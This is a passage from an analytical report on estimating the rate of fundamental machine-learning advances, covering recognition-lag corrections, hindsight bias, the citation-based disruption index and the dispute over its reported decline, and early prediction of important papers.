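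Suppose, for illustration, that the field recognises 40% of advances within three years and has so far recognised one from 2023. The estimate for 2023 is then 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 advances. Even if the 40% is exactly right, this estimate is extremely uncertain because it is based on a single recognised advance. If each advance has an independent 40% chance of early recognition, the chance that exactly one is recognised is 40% when the true number is one, 48% when it is two, 43% when it is three and 35% when it is four. A 90% confidence interval for the true number runs from one to nine.

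The correction is much more stable for the whole list. This estimate assumes that by the end of 2026 the field has recognised 30% of the advances from 2024, 40% of those from 2023, and ten percentage points more for each earlier year, up to 100% for 2017 and earlier. These shares add up to 17.2 over 2005 to 2024, so the twenty years provide as much information as 17.2 fully observed ones. Dividing six advances by 17.2 gives a rate of about 0.35 a year, compared with an uncorrected rate of 0.3. Slow recognition therefore matters a lot when judging whether advances have recently sped up or slowed down, but fairly little when estimating a long-run average.

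Dividing by a share fails when the recent count is zero, because the answer is zero whatever the share. Actuaries with sparse data often use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which keeps the observed count and adds the number still expected at the long-run rate. With a rate of 0.3 a year and 60% of recognition still to come, the estimate for 2023 is 1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 1.2 advances. If nothing had been recognised yet, it would be about 0.2. These figures are more believable than the 2.5 and zero that division gives, but they depend on a known long-run rate and will hide a real change in it.

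Both methods need a value for $F(a)$, which has to come from older advances. An analyst must decide what date counts as recognition for each of them, such as the first prize, the thousandth citation or the year textbooks included it. The delay may also have changed since then. If the true share recognised at three years were 20% rather than 40%, the simple estimate would double to five. Correcting for hype lowers the estimate. If only half of the ideas hailed within three years hold up, one recognised idea implies 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25 advances.

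### Keeping hindsight out of the labels

Preventing the errors would be better than correcting them afterward. One approach is to have raters judge each idea only from documents written within, say, a year of its publication, such as peer reviews, contest results and news reports. This takes a lot of archival work, and many conferences never released their reviews. The documents can also be poor evidence. NeurIPS published the reviewers' comments on the poker paper that won in 2017, and one reviewer admitted to not knowing the literature on such games very well. Using contemporary documents restores forgotten failures to the list, but it doesn't reveal advances that nobody noticed at the time. Raters would also still know what became of the Transformer, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that trying to ignore this knowledge is not enough.

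Raters who don't know the outcome would solve that problem, but they are hard to find because almost anyone able to judge a paper on machine translation has heard of the Transformer. Statisticians or physicists could rate descriptions with the names and later history removed, though they would miss some of what specialists saw. A language model trained only on text from before the paper could also rate it, if its developers managed to keep later text out. Even partial blinding would be useful, because giving one group of raters the outcomes and withholding them from another, as Fischhoff did, would measure how much hindsight changes the count. But blind raters can't identify an advance whose importance depended on later hardware or data.

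Registering predictions in advance is the most reliable approach and the slowest. Each year, a panel would record the probability that each promising new paper will meet the written rule ten years later. The written record matters because people misremember their own forecasts. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates two weeks to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

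Such a panel would measure the share of hailed ideas that survive and the share of eventual advances that experts spot early, both of which the actuarial correction has to assume. It would take about ten years to produce results and could not help with the years before it started. It would also miss papers that nobody nominated, unless it rated a random sample of the rest. A small trial could start now, with predictions of the next few NeurIPS test-of-time awards. Almost everyone would name the Transformer for 2027, so the useful predictions would be about more recent papers.

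## Calculating how disruptive a paper is from its citations

Raters, prize committees and prediction panels judge a paper by opinion. Citations record how later researchers used it, and anyone with the same data can repeat a calculation based on them. But a plain citation count doesn't show whether the paper replaced earlier work or made it more useful. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index, or CD index, in 2017 to make this distinction for patents. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) dates its first use on scientific papers to 2019.

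### The formula

To score a paper, known as the focal paper, an analyst takes the papers published within a fixed period after it, often five years, and counts three kinds:

- $N_F$ is the number that cite the focal paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- $N_B$ is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

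The score is

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

and runs from −1 to 1. With AlexNet as the focal paper, a later paper that cites AlexNet and nothing that AlexNet cited adds to $N_F$. A paper that cites both AlexNet and the 1980s work on backpropagation adds to $N_B$, and one that cites only the backpropagation work adds to $N_R$. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper without its sources, as if it had made them obsolete. Researchers call a paper with a negative score consolidating, because the people who cite it usually cite its sources as well.

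Suppose 60 papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references. The score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. If one of the references were extremely popular, so that 920 papers cited only the references, the score would be 40 / 1,000, or 0.04. That is 90% lower, even though the same 80 papers cite the focal paper in the same way.

Funk and Owen-Smith included $N_R$ to reduce the score of a work that most of its field ignored. Leibel and Bornmann point out that this works only for positive scores. A larger $N_R$ raises a negative score toward zero, which makes the paper appear less consolidating. For example, if 20 papers cite only the focal paper and 60 cite both it and its references, the score is −0.4 when $N_R$ is 20 and −0.04 when $N_R$ is 920.

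The index also doesn't account for scale. A paper with counts of 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 scores the same 0.4 as the one with 60, 20 and 20. Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a second version that gives more weight to heavily cited work. Leibel and Bornmann describe a later proposal that classes a paper as revolutionary only if both its citation count and its disruption score are high. This suits a list of fundamental advances better, since an advance must have wide influence to qualify. High scores still may not mark real breakthroughs, and Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, deny that the index measures innovation.

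### Variants and citation windows

The simplest variant drops $N_R$:

$$D' = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B}$$

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show how the two versions are related:

$$D = \frac{D'}{1 + R}, \qquad R = \frac{N_R}{N_F + N_B}$$

In both examples $D'$ is 0.5, while $R$ is 0.25 in the first and 11.5 in the second. Dividing $D'$ by $1 + R$ gives the original scores of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. The simpler variant has a weakness too, because it classifies the vast majority of papers as disruptive.

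Another variant, DI5, counts a later paper towards $N_B$ only if it cites the focal paper and at least five of the focal paper's references. One shared reference is weak evidence that the later paper still depends on the older work, especially if the reference is to a tool that nearly everyone cites, such as the Adam training method. The table assumes that 8 of the 20 papers meet the five-reference threshold, so the other 12 drop out of the calculation.

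| Version | $N_R$ = 20 | $N_R$ = 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Without $N_R$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DI5 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Leibel and Bornmann conclude that DI5 agrees better than the original index with other measures of disruptiveness, although they find the evidence not entirely conclusive. They also describe a version for a single journal, *Scientometrics*, that replaces the focal paper's references with those of every paper the journal published that year. An analyst could do the same with one year of NeurIPS papers to find those that departed most from the work cited in that year's papers.

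The citation window matters because scores change as citations come in. With a five-year window, an analyst in late 2026 can score the Transformer and the 2020 diffusion paper but has to wait until 2030 to score DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on reasoning models. A ten-year window is fairer to ideas that take a long time to be recognized, but it can't yet be used to score the Transformer. An unlimited window allows every paper to be scored but gives older papers more time to collect citations.

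### The reported fall in disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that average disruption scores fell by around 90% in various disciplines between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero (Curry and Waltman, *Disruption eruption*, 2026). More than 300 news outlets covered the finding, and it came up in US Congressional hearings.

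If science has become much less disruptive, that is a reason to doubt that advances in machine learning arrive at a constant rate. But the reported decline is in the disruptiveness of the average paper, and the number of highly disruptive papers seems to have stayed roughly stable.

The dispute about the finding began with papers that have no recorded references. For these papers, $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, because the database can't count citations to references it doesn't list. If such a paper is cited even once, its score is $N_F / N_F = 1$.

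Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them by dropping the highest values from a chart of the scores, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

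The original study relied largely on Web of Science, a subscription database whose records its authors were not allowed to share. To see how many references the papers had, Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, an open database with nearly 40 million papers from the period. In SciSciNet, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. They then checked the originals of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, chosen at random, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references that the databases had failed to record.

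Better record-keeping over the decades can by itself lower the average score. In a hypothetical example, every correctly recorded paper scores 0.02 in both 1945 and 2010, but 30% of the 1945 papers and 2% of the 2010 papers lack recorded references and therefore score 1. The 1945 average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.31. The 2010 average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. The average falls by 87% even though the science has not changed.

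The result most relevant to machine learning comes from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. Holst and colleagues examined 1.68 million of its papers from 1970 to 2010 and found that 182,398 of them, or 11%, scored 1, and that 85% of those had no recorded references. The decline again disappeared when they excluded the papers that scored 1. In SciSciNet, it disappeared with both a five-year and a ten-year window.

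Park, Leahey and Funk ran checks in 2023 for problems caused by changing citation habits. One was a regression that adjusted for the number of references in each paper. It assumed that every additional reference changes the score by the same amount, so it couldn't capture the sudden jump to 1 at zero references. Another check shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references the same. Papers with no references therefore still had none after the shuffle, and Holst and colleagues found nearly the same decline in the shuffled networks as in the real ones.

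Even so, the critics' own regression doesn't remove the decline entirely. When they added a separate term for papers without references, the estimated fall in SciSciNet between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For patents between 1980 and 2010, it shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

### The reply from the original authors

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) emphasize this remaining decline. When they ran the critics' regression on the original data, scores still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They compare the fall for papers to the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131.

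They also reanalyzed SciSciNet, leaving out every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the 13.2-point shift towards citing older work over the same years. However, percentiles can exaggerate changes because most scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in a paper's score can move it past many others.

Park and colleagues' objections to the critics' data are stronger. They matched about four fifths of the SciSciNet entries to a database with more detailed labels and found that 20% of the matched entries were not research. These non-research entries included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, along with 1.5 million books and proceedings. The sample also contained children's books from the *Captain Underpants* series. Items like these rarely cite anything,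 and their share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. A falling share of entries without references could therefore reflect a change in what SciSciNet contains, even if record-keeping did not improve.

Park and colleagues then looked up the 100 papers that the critics had opened. Web of Science contained 48 of them and had the references for 45. The other three were not part of the 2023 analysis. The 93% figure is therefore poor evidence about the data behind the original finding, but this doesn't show that those data were sound. Neither side opened a random sample of the 972,161 Web of Science papers that scored 1, which would be a more direct test.

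Some papers really cite nothing. Park and colleagues mention the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's paper on the invention of holography. Deleting every entry without references would remove these papers along with the entries whose references are missing by mistake.

The two sides also disagree about the shuffled networks. According to Park and colleagues, shuffling leaves $N_R$ essentially unchanged, so any trend in $N_R$ will appear in both the real and the shuffled data. When they used the variant without $N_R$, scores fell in the real networks and stayed flat in the shuffled ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because random shuffling breaks up nearly all the cases in which a later paper cites both a work and its references. The shuffled average is therefore close to the maximum of 1 every year and can change little.

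*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics first submitted it. The critique's title had become milder, saying that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. But VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, said in a statement that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though it added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, called the remaining decline large.

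The critics say they reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that their conclusion holds there too. Funk told The Economist that they did the reconstruction improperly. Curry and Waltman, who don't take a side, think open data would have made it much easier for each group to check the other's claims. In *Meta Morsels 3* (October 2026), Curry described the dispute as "not yet fully resolved".

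Missing references probably caused a large part of the reported decline in the disruptiveness of papers, but some decline probably remains after accounting for them. How much remains depends on the database and on which documents the analyst keeps.

### Citation inflation

Reference lists have been getting longer, which would make disruption hard to measure even with perfect citation records. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and colleagues call the growth in citations from longer lists and more papers "citation inflation". The total number of citations that scientists make grows by about 5% a year, doubling roughly every 14 years.

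They argue that longer reference lists push the score towards zero. Let $n$ be the number of papers published in a year and $r$ the average length of their reference lists. A later paper can cite the focal paper only once, however long its list is, so $N_F + N_B$ grows in proportion to $n$. Any citation that the field makes could go to one of the focal paper's references, so $N_R$ grows in proportion to $n \times r$. The ratio $R$ therefore grows in proportion to $r$, and the score shrinks as $R$ grows.

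In the earlier example with a score of 0.04, $R$ was 11.5. If reference lists double in length, $R$ becomes 23 and the score falls to 0.5 / 24, or 0.02. Petersen and colleagues give a similar illustration with two papers that differ only in how often other papers cite one of their references. The score is 0.69 with a citation rate typical of the 1980s and 0.45 with one typical of the 2000s.

The 2023 study tried to correct for this by subtracting the focal paper's number of references from $N_R$. Petersen and colleagues show that this hardly helps, because subtracting $r$ from a quantity proportional to $n \times r$ leaves $(n - 1) \times r$, and $n$ is very large. Dropping $N_R$ altogether reduces the problem but may not remove it. A later paper that cites the focal paper is more likely to also cite one of its sources if it has a long reference list, and it then counts toward $N_B$ instead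 of $N_F$.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of reference lists. Disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015, but the changes over the whole period amounted to only 0.00045, or 6% of a standard deviation, which is close to no trend.

These results cover a period that starts after the steepest part of the reported decline, and the sample leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations. The citation limit would exclude AlexNet, residual networks and the Transformer, so the analysis can show that the typical paper barely changed, but not whether the most influential ones did.

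### The inventory of 105 studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and the large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the five authors, and their reply to Holst and colleagues is on the list, so it is not an independent assessment of their work. The selection method was reasonably open. The team gathered 1,587 works that cite any of four prominent articles on disruption, added others by hand, and kept those with data on change over time, whatever the direction.

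A count of studies can overstate the evidence if many of them share a flaw. The inventory lists 20 studies that use the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and another seven that use SciSciNet, which is derived from it. If the Microsoft Academic Graph's older records are missing references, all 27 studies could be affected. Citation inflation could affect many more, including studies that use better databases.

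Studies that don't use citations avoid both problems. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others looked at how often new firms displace old ones. These are the most useful entries in the inventory for judging whether the decline is real, though they concern inventions and businesses more than scientific papers.

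The entries on car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints are harder to interpret. In the phone study, for example, each company's most disruptive products were its first. The earliest items in any dataset have few recorded predecessors, which may raise their scores for much the same reason that missing references do.

Wu and colleagues also list exceptions, including a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology, and a rise in AI research after 2014. The average for all of science is therefore a poor substitute for a calculation based on machine learning papers.

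### What an analyst needs to report

Anyone who publishes disruption scores for machine learning should state five choices, since each can change the result:

- Database: the name is not enough without the date of download, because Web of Science, for one, regularly adds and removes content.
- Document types: editorials and children's books should go, but conference papers have to stay. A filter for journal articles would delete AlexNet, residual networks and the Transformer. The analyst should also say whether a preprint and its conference version count as one paper.
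- Missing references: the options are to score such entries as 1, treat them as undefined or repair them by hand. Checking the reference lists of twenty candidate advances is easy. Checking the many thousands of papers that cite them is not, and gaps there also raise scores, because a paper that cited both the advance and its sources can look as if it cited only the advance.
- Variant: reporting the original index beside DI5 and the version without $N_R$ would show whether a paper's rank depends on the formula.
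- Window: the report should give its length and say whether publication dates are exact. DBLP records only the year, so Holst and colleagues counted citations to the focal paper from its year of publication onward but began counting $N_R$ a year later.

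## Whether disruption scores identify important advances

Even a carefully calculated disruption score is useful for counting advances only if important papers tend to score high. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores mainly with Nobel Prizes, journal editors' lists of milestones and scientists' opinions of their own papers.

### Nobel Prizes and physics milestones

The best-known evidence for the index comes from a 2019 study of 877 Nobel-winning papers. Leibel and Bornmann report that these papers averaged a score of 0.10, which placed them among the most disruptive 2% of papers from the same period. Later studies chose their comparison papers differently and got different results. One compared 557 Nobel papers with the same number of random papers from the same journals and found nearly identical average scores, 0.236 and 0.239. Another compared 268 prize-winning papers with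 papers that had almost the same number of citations. The prize-winning papers scored lower, significantly so on the DI5 variant.

Matching papers by citations is a demanding but fair test, because anyone can look up a citation count and the index is worth calculating only if it adds information beyond that count. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, tested whether it does on 302 Nobel papers among 23.7 million others, and on 278 papers that editors of American Physical Society journals had named as milestones. They estimated how a paper's odds of being on each list changed with its citations, its disruption score and its score on their own new measure. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which the odds change when one of these rises and the other two stay the same. A ratio of 1 means no change in the odds.

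| Predictor | Nobel papers | Physics milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index, per ten percentile points | Not significant (95% interval 0.96 to 1.03) | Not significant (95% interval 0.99 to 1.06) |
| New measure, per ten percentile points | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Citations, per increase of two to three times | 5.55 | 6.14 |

Citations were by far the best predictor. Moving from the middle of the new measure to the very top multiplies the odds of a Nobel Prize by about 4.3 (1.34⁵). Having two to three times as many citations has a larger effect. Only about 1 paper in 78,000 in the sample had won, and multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives about 1 in 18,000. The new measure therefore contains information about importance, but is not enough on its own to identify the winners.

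The citation result is partly circular, because committees and editors can see which papers are famous, and a prize brings a paper more citations. The new measure has a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues calculated it from citations up to 2019, many of which came after the prizes.

They also randomly shuffled the citation network while preserving each paper's number of citations and references and the age gaps between papers. The Nobel papers' disruption scores became even more concentrated in the top 10%. Their high scores in the real network are therefore probably due more to how many citations and references they have than to which papers cite them.

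The DI5 variant, which ignores weak overlaps with a paper's references, has done better than the original index in most comparisons. Leibel and Bornmann describe a 2023 study of physics papers that included review articles, which summarise existing work and so should score low. The average percentile was 64 on the original index and 84 on DI5 for milestone papers, 70 and 87 for Nobel papers, and 65 and 59 for reviews. An analyst who must choose one version should probably choose DI5, although it did worst in the study that matched prize winners by citations.

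### How one citation can reverse a score

Some of the Nobel papers in Kim and colleagues' sample scored near the bottom of the disruption index. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all involved either simultaneous discoveries or a single discovery that its authors had split between two papers.

Suppose papers A and B report the same discovery, and 100 later papers cite both of them but none of their references. If no other later papers cite those references, A and B each score (100 − 0) / 100, or 1. If B had included a single citation to A, all 100 later papers would cite both B and one of its references. B's score would then be (0 − 100) / 100, or −1, while A would still score 1.

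Something similar happened to the papers on the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass. François Englert and Robert Brout described the mechanism in 1964, and Peter Higgs published it independently soon afterward. Higgs's paper cited theirs and has a score of −0.27, in the bottom 0.1%. Without that citation, its score would have been 0.28, in the top 1.3%. In 1974, two teams announced the discovery of the J/ψ particle in the same journal issue. Their papers cited each other, and both have negative scores.

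This flaw matters for a list of machine learning advances because related papers in the field often appear at nearly the same time. For example, the residual network paper cites the slightly older Highway Networks, so every later paper that cites both counts as evidence that residual networks consolidated existing work.

### A measure based on the whole network

Kim and colleagues' own measure uses an embedding, which represents each item as a list of numbers (a vector) so that related items have similar vectors. Their method works much like word2vec, one of the advances on the wide list, but treats papers as words and chains of citations as sentences.

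A program starts at a paper, follows one of its references at random, then follows one of that paper's references, and so on. It does this many times from every paper. Each paper $i$ has two vectors: a past vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the work it draws on and a future vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ for the work that draws on it. The model uses them to estimate the probability that a chain passing through paper $i$ will reach an older paper $j$ within a few steps:

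$$\Pr(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of paper $i$'s past vector and paper $j$'s future vector, which is larger when the two point in similar directions. The sum covers every paper in the database. Training adjusts the vectors to give higher probabilities to the papers that the chains really reach. This moves a paper's past vector toward the works it builds on and its future vector toward the works that build on it. The score is the cosine distance between the two:

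$$\Delta_i = 1 - \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the paper's past and future vectors. If later researchers still rely on the same older works, the two vectors point in similar directions and the score is close to 0. If they no longer do, the vectors diverge, and the score is 1 when they are at right angles. One extra citation changes the score little because the vectors depend on many chains. Both Higgs mechanism papers score about 1.00, in the top 4.1%, and the J/ψ papers score 0.99 and 0.97.

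The vectors can also help decide whether two papers report one advance or two, since papers that report the same discovery tend to have similar future vectors. Kim and colleagues found the pairs of physics papers from the same year with the closest future vectors, and checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 reported independent simultaneous discoveries, and another 30 reported findings that the same authors had published in several papers.

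Tracking how scores change over time takes a lot of computation. To find out how the Transformer would have scored in 2019, an analyst would have to retrain the whole model on citations up to that year. The method also leaves out papers with no citations or no recorded references.

### Authors' views of their own work

Prizes cover very few papers, so *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, used a survey in which researchers in Norway rated their own papers. The final sample had 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 27% of them groundbreaking. When the team compared papers by the same author using a five-year citation window, the groundbreaking ones scored slightly lower than the rest on the original index and did not differ significantly on DI5. Both versions looked worse as indicators of groundbreaking research when the team restricted the sample to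 papers with the most complete citation data.

This is fairly weak evidence about fundamental advances. A standard that a quarter of papers meet is far looser than the standard for even the wide list, and people may overrate their own work. The scores also varied very little, with half of them between −0.005 and 0. But the result suggests that the index can't reliably separate good papers from ordinary ones.

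A likely explanation is that most important work doesn't make earlier work obsolete. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers behind the journal *Science*'s "Breakthrough of the Year" announcements. About 77% answered a known question in a way that fit existing theory, and only 11% challenged the existing literature.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They interviewed a panel of scientists, identified ten landmark breakthroughs on which the panel strongly agreed, and found that nearly all had displaced a dominant idea in their field. The index correctly gives high scores to some breakthroughs of this kind, such as Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced a rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey and scores 0.96. The 2001 draft of the human genome, also a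 major achievement, scores −0.005.

The two findings are compatible if only the most famous breakthroughs tend to displace older ideas. Hindsight may also contribute, since people can more easily name the idea that was displaced once they know what replaced it. In machine learning, the Transformer clearly displaced an older design, but reasoning models added a stage of training to existing language models, so a measure of displacement could easily miss them.

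### Foundations and tools

High scores can also come from papers that displaced nothing. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, divide the citations a paper receives into three types, according to what else the citing paper cites:

- Foundation: it cites more of the focal paper's other followers than of the focal paper's references, which suggests that it treats the focal paper as the start of a line of research.
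- Extension: it cites more of the focal paper's references than of its followers, which suggests that it treats the focal paper as one step in an older line.
- Generalisation: it cites none of either, which suggests that it uses the focal paper as a tool or as background.

The share of each type gives a paper three scores that add up to 1, with ties split equally between foundation and extension. For example, the Transformer paper cites the paper on the LSTM, the older network design, along with many works that built on the LSTM, so this is a foundation citation. It cites the paper on dropout almost in isolation. The Transformer simply uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to stop a network from memorising its examples. The disruption index treats these two citations the same way.

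Across 23.4 million papers, the disruption index had a correlation of 0.37 with generalisation, −0.37 with extension and only 0.05 with foundation. Based on the squared correlations, generalisation accounts for about 14% of the variation in disruption scores and foundation for about 0.25%.

This is partly because of how the disruption score is calculated. A paper that makes a generalisation citation cites none of the focal paper's references, so it always raises the score, but a paper that makes a foundation citation may cite some of them and so lower it. For example, a later paper might cite AlexNet, ten networks that followed it and one of its sources. Fang and Evans would count that paper as evidence that AlexNet was a foundation, while under the original index it would count as evidence that AlexNet was consolidating.

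Ranking machine learning papers by disruption is therefore likely to put many useful tools near the top, such as the Adam training method. This is a reasonable way to find candidates for the wide list, but not for the strict one. The foundation score seems closer to the idea of an advance that later work builds on, though nobody appears to have tested it against prizes. A paper with a high generalisation score can also be a fundamental advance. Fang and Evans consider the attention mechanism a prime example of generalisation, because researchers in computer vision and biology took it up too.

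The distinction also affects how to interpret the reported decline in disruption. Fang and Evans found that the average foundation score fell from 0.044 to 0.036 between 1991 and 2023, while generalisation rose from 0.163 to 0.360. Wu and colleagues count this study as evidence of decline, but they describe generalisation as falling when the study found that it rose.

### Disruption in AI research

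Five studies report a trend for AI itself. Wu and colleagues summarise three of them: two 2024 papers, each with a first author named Tang, and a 2026 analysis of patents by Cao and Cai. The other two are *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, by Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), and *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau.

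| Data | Period | Trend in average disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 646,100 AI papers, scored from citations | 1950–2019 | Fell until 2014, then rose |
| 665,000 AI papers, scored from their text | 1961–2023 | Fell |
| AI conference papers (Liang and colleagues) | 1995–2020 | Rose sharply after 2010 |
| AI patents (Cao and Cai) | 1976–2020 | Fell over the last two decades in nearly all subfields |
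| 16,202 papers from four AI conferences (Lau and Lau) | 2020–2024 | Fell in 2021, then rose in 2023 and 2024 |

The rise in citation-based scores during the 2010s fits the history of deep learning, which replaced many older techniques after AlexNet. But the text-based study found a continued decline over those years, so the rise may partly reflect how researchers cite. The citation-based study uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, whose older records may lack references. Missing references would exaggerate the fall before 2014 but wouldn't easily explain the rise after it.

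The patent results concern a different activity from research, because companies patent applications of a method as well as the method itself. The average patent can therefore become less disruptive while research makes large advances. Only the student project extends to 2024, but its evidence is weak because its newest papers had little time to collect citations, and scores based on few citations are erratic.

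These trends cannot be converted into an arrival rate because they are averages over thousands of papers, and the middle list has only six advances. If six papers in a set of 646,100 scored 1 instead of 0, the average would rise by less than 0.00001.

Liang and colleagues also found that industry papers had an average disruption score 42% higher than academic papers. Industry teams produced 25 leading models in 2022, while academic teams produced 2. Academic papers scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual their combinations of references were. The 42% difference may be small in absolute terms, because average disruption scores are usually close to zero. The evidence for it is also weaker than reported, since the test statistic of 2.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, not one below 0.001.

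A study of 143,000 AI researchers in Wu and colleagues' inventory found that researchers' work became less disruptive after they moved from universities to companies. Both results could be right if companies hire researchers whose earlier work was unusually disruptive. Either way, where research is done affects the scores, so a shift of AI research from universities to companies could change the average score even if the rate of advances stayed the same.

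### What distorts the scores in machine learning

Machine learning papers often appear first as preprints, then in revised versions, and finally at a conference. If a database lists the preprint and the conference paper separately, each receives only some of the citations. A later paper that cites the conference version and one of its sources should count toward $N_B$, but for the preprint it counts toward $N_R$, as if its authors had ignored the advance. The versions can also have different reference lists. Li and colleagues compared the preprint and published versions of 3,382 papers and found that revision tended to add references from other fields and lower the disruption score. Analysts should merge the versions and say which reference list they used.

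Fast turnover distorts scores in the opposite direction. AI researchers tend to cite recent work, and Liang and colleagues suggest that papers which don't attract attention quickly may never be cited. If researchers stop citing five-year-old papers simply because they are old, later work will cite a new paper without citing its references, and the new paper will appear disruptive even if it didn't replace them. This could account for some of the rise in scores during the 2010s, when the field was growing quickly.

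Standard tools eventually stop receiving citations because everyone knows them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and Li and colleagues give the example of John Nash's work on equilibrium in game theory. The Transformer uses the shortcuts from residual networks, and its paper cites the residual network paper. Many later researchers who use the Transformer don't cite residual networks because they are so well known, and each omission makes it look as if the Transformer replaced a technique that it contains.

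Work that companies never publish, such as the training method behind OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, has no disruption score, and any citations for the idea go to other papers. As more leading research becomes secret, a citation-based count of advances will fall whatever formula it uses, even if advances continue at the same rate.

### Predicting important papers early

With a five-year window, a forecaster can't score the papers of 2026 until 2031, and even five years may be too short. Leibel and Bornmann cite a study of 646 Nobel papers in which those published after 1980 took longer than earlier ones to reach positive scores. Li and colleagues found that new methods take longer to displace old ones than new theories do, which is a problem for machine learning, where most advances are methods.

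There is little evidence that disruption scores predict anything. Leibel and Bornmann found only one detailed study, which used a related measure of originality on 546 papers by life scientists in Japan. Papers with higher originality scores were more likely to be among the most-cited 10% later. Reaching the top 10% is a much lower bar than being a fundamental advance, and the measure itself relies on citations received after publication. Lau and Lau suggested that some AI papers with few citations and very high disruption scores might become influential later. A few may, but a paper with only three citations can score 1 by chance.

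Systems designed for prediction have done better. DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT introduced in 2021, learns from how a paper's place in the scientific literature changes over time and predicts which papers will be in the top 5% on an age-adjusted measure of influence. In a blinded test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014.

Finding 95% of the important cases is impressive, but such a system could also select many unimportant papers. Suppose machine learning produces 20,000 papers a year, and one of them is an advance that belongs on the wide list. A system that selects the top 5% will choose 1,000 papers. Even if there is a 95% chance that the advance is among them, each selected paper has only about a 1 in 1,050 chance of being the advance. The system would give experts a much shorter reading list, but the number of papers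 it selects wouldn't be a count of advances.

Other researchers predict topics instead of papers. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues published a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers, in which a link joins two concepts that have appeared together in a paper. They compared ten methods for predicting which unlinked concepts researchers would combine next. The best methods used carefully chosen network features and did better than systems that learned everything from the data. This approach can anticipate new combinations, but it can't predict a concept that isn't in the network yet, such as the Transformer before 2017.

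Language models can judge the content of an idea before anyone has cited it. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave a system pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asked which would do better on benchmarks. They used only papers published after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have seen the results. The system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search for earlier papers, chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs. On a set of language-processing ideas it scored 64%, against 49% for human experts. Models have improved a lot since, so current systems can probably do better.

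Predicting test results is still some way from predicting importance, because an advance can begin with a small gain, as layer-by-layer pretraining did.

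## Measuring an advance by the computing power it saves

Analysts measure the computing power a new method saves by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's computing power would have to grow to match the new method's performance. If an old network design needs 50 units of computing power to reach the performance that a new design reaches with 10, the new design's gain is 5.

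### Calculating the gain

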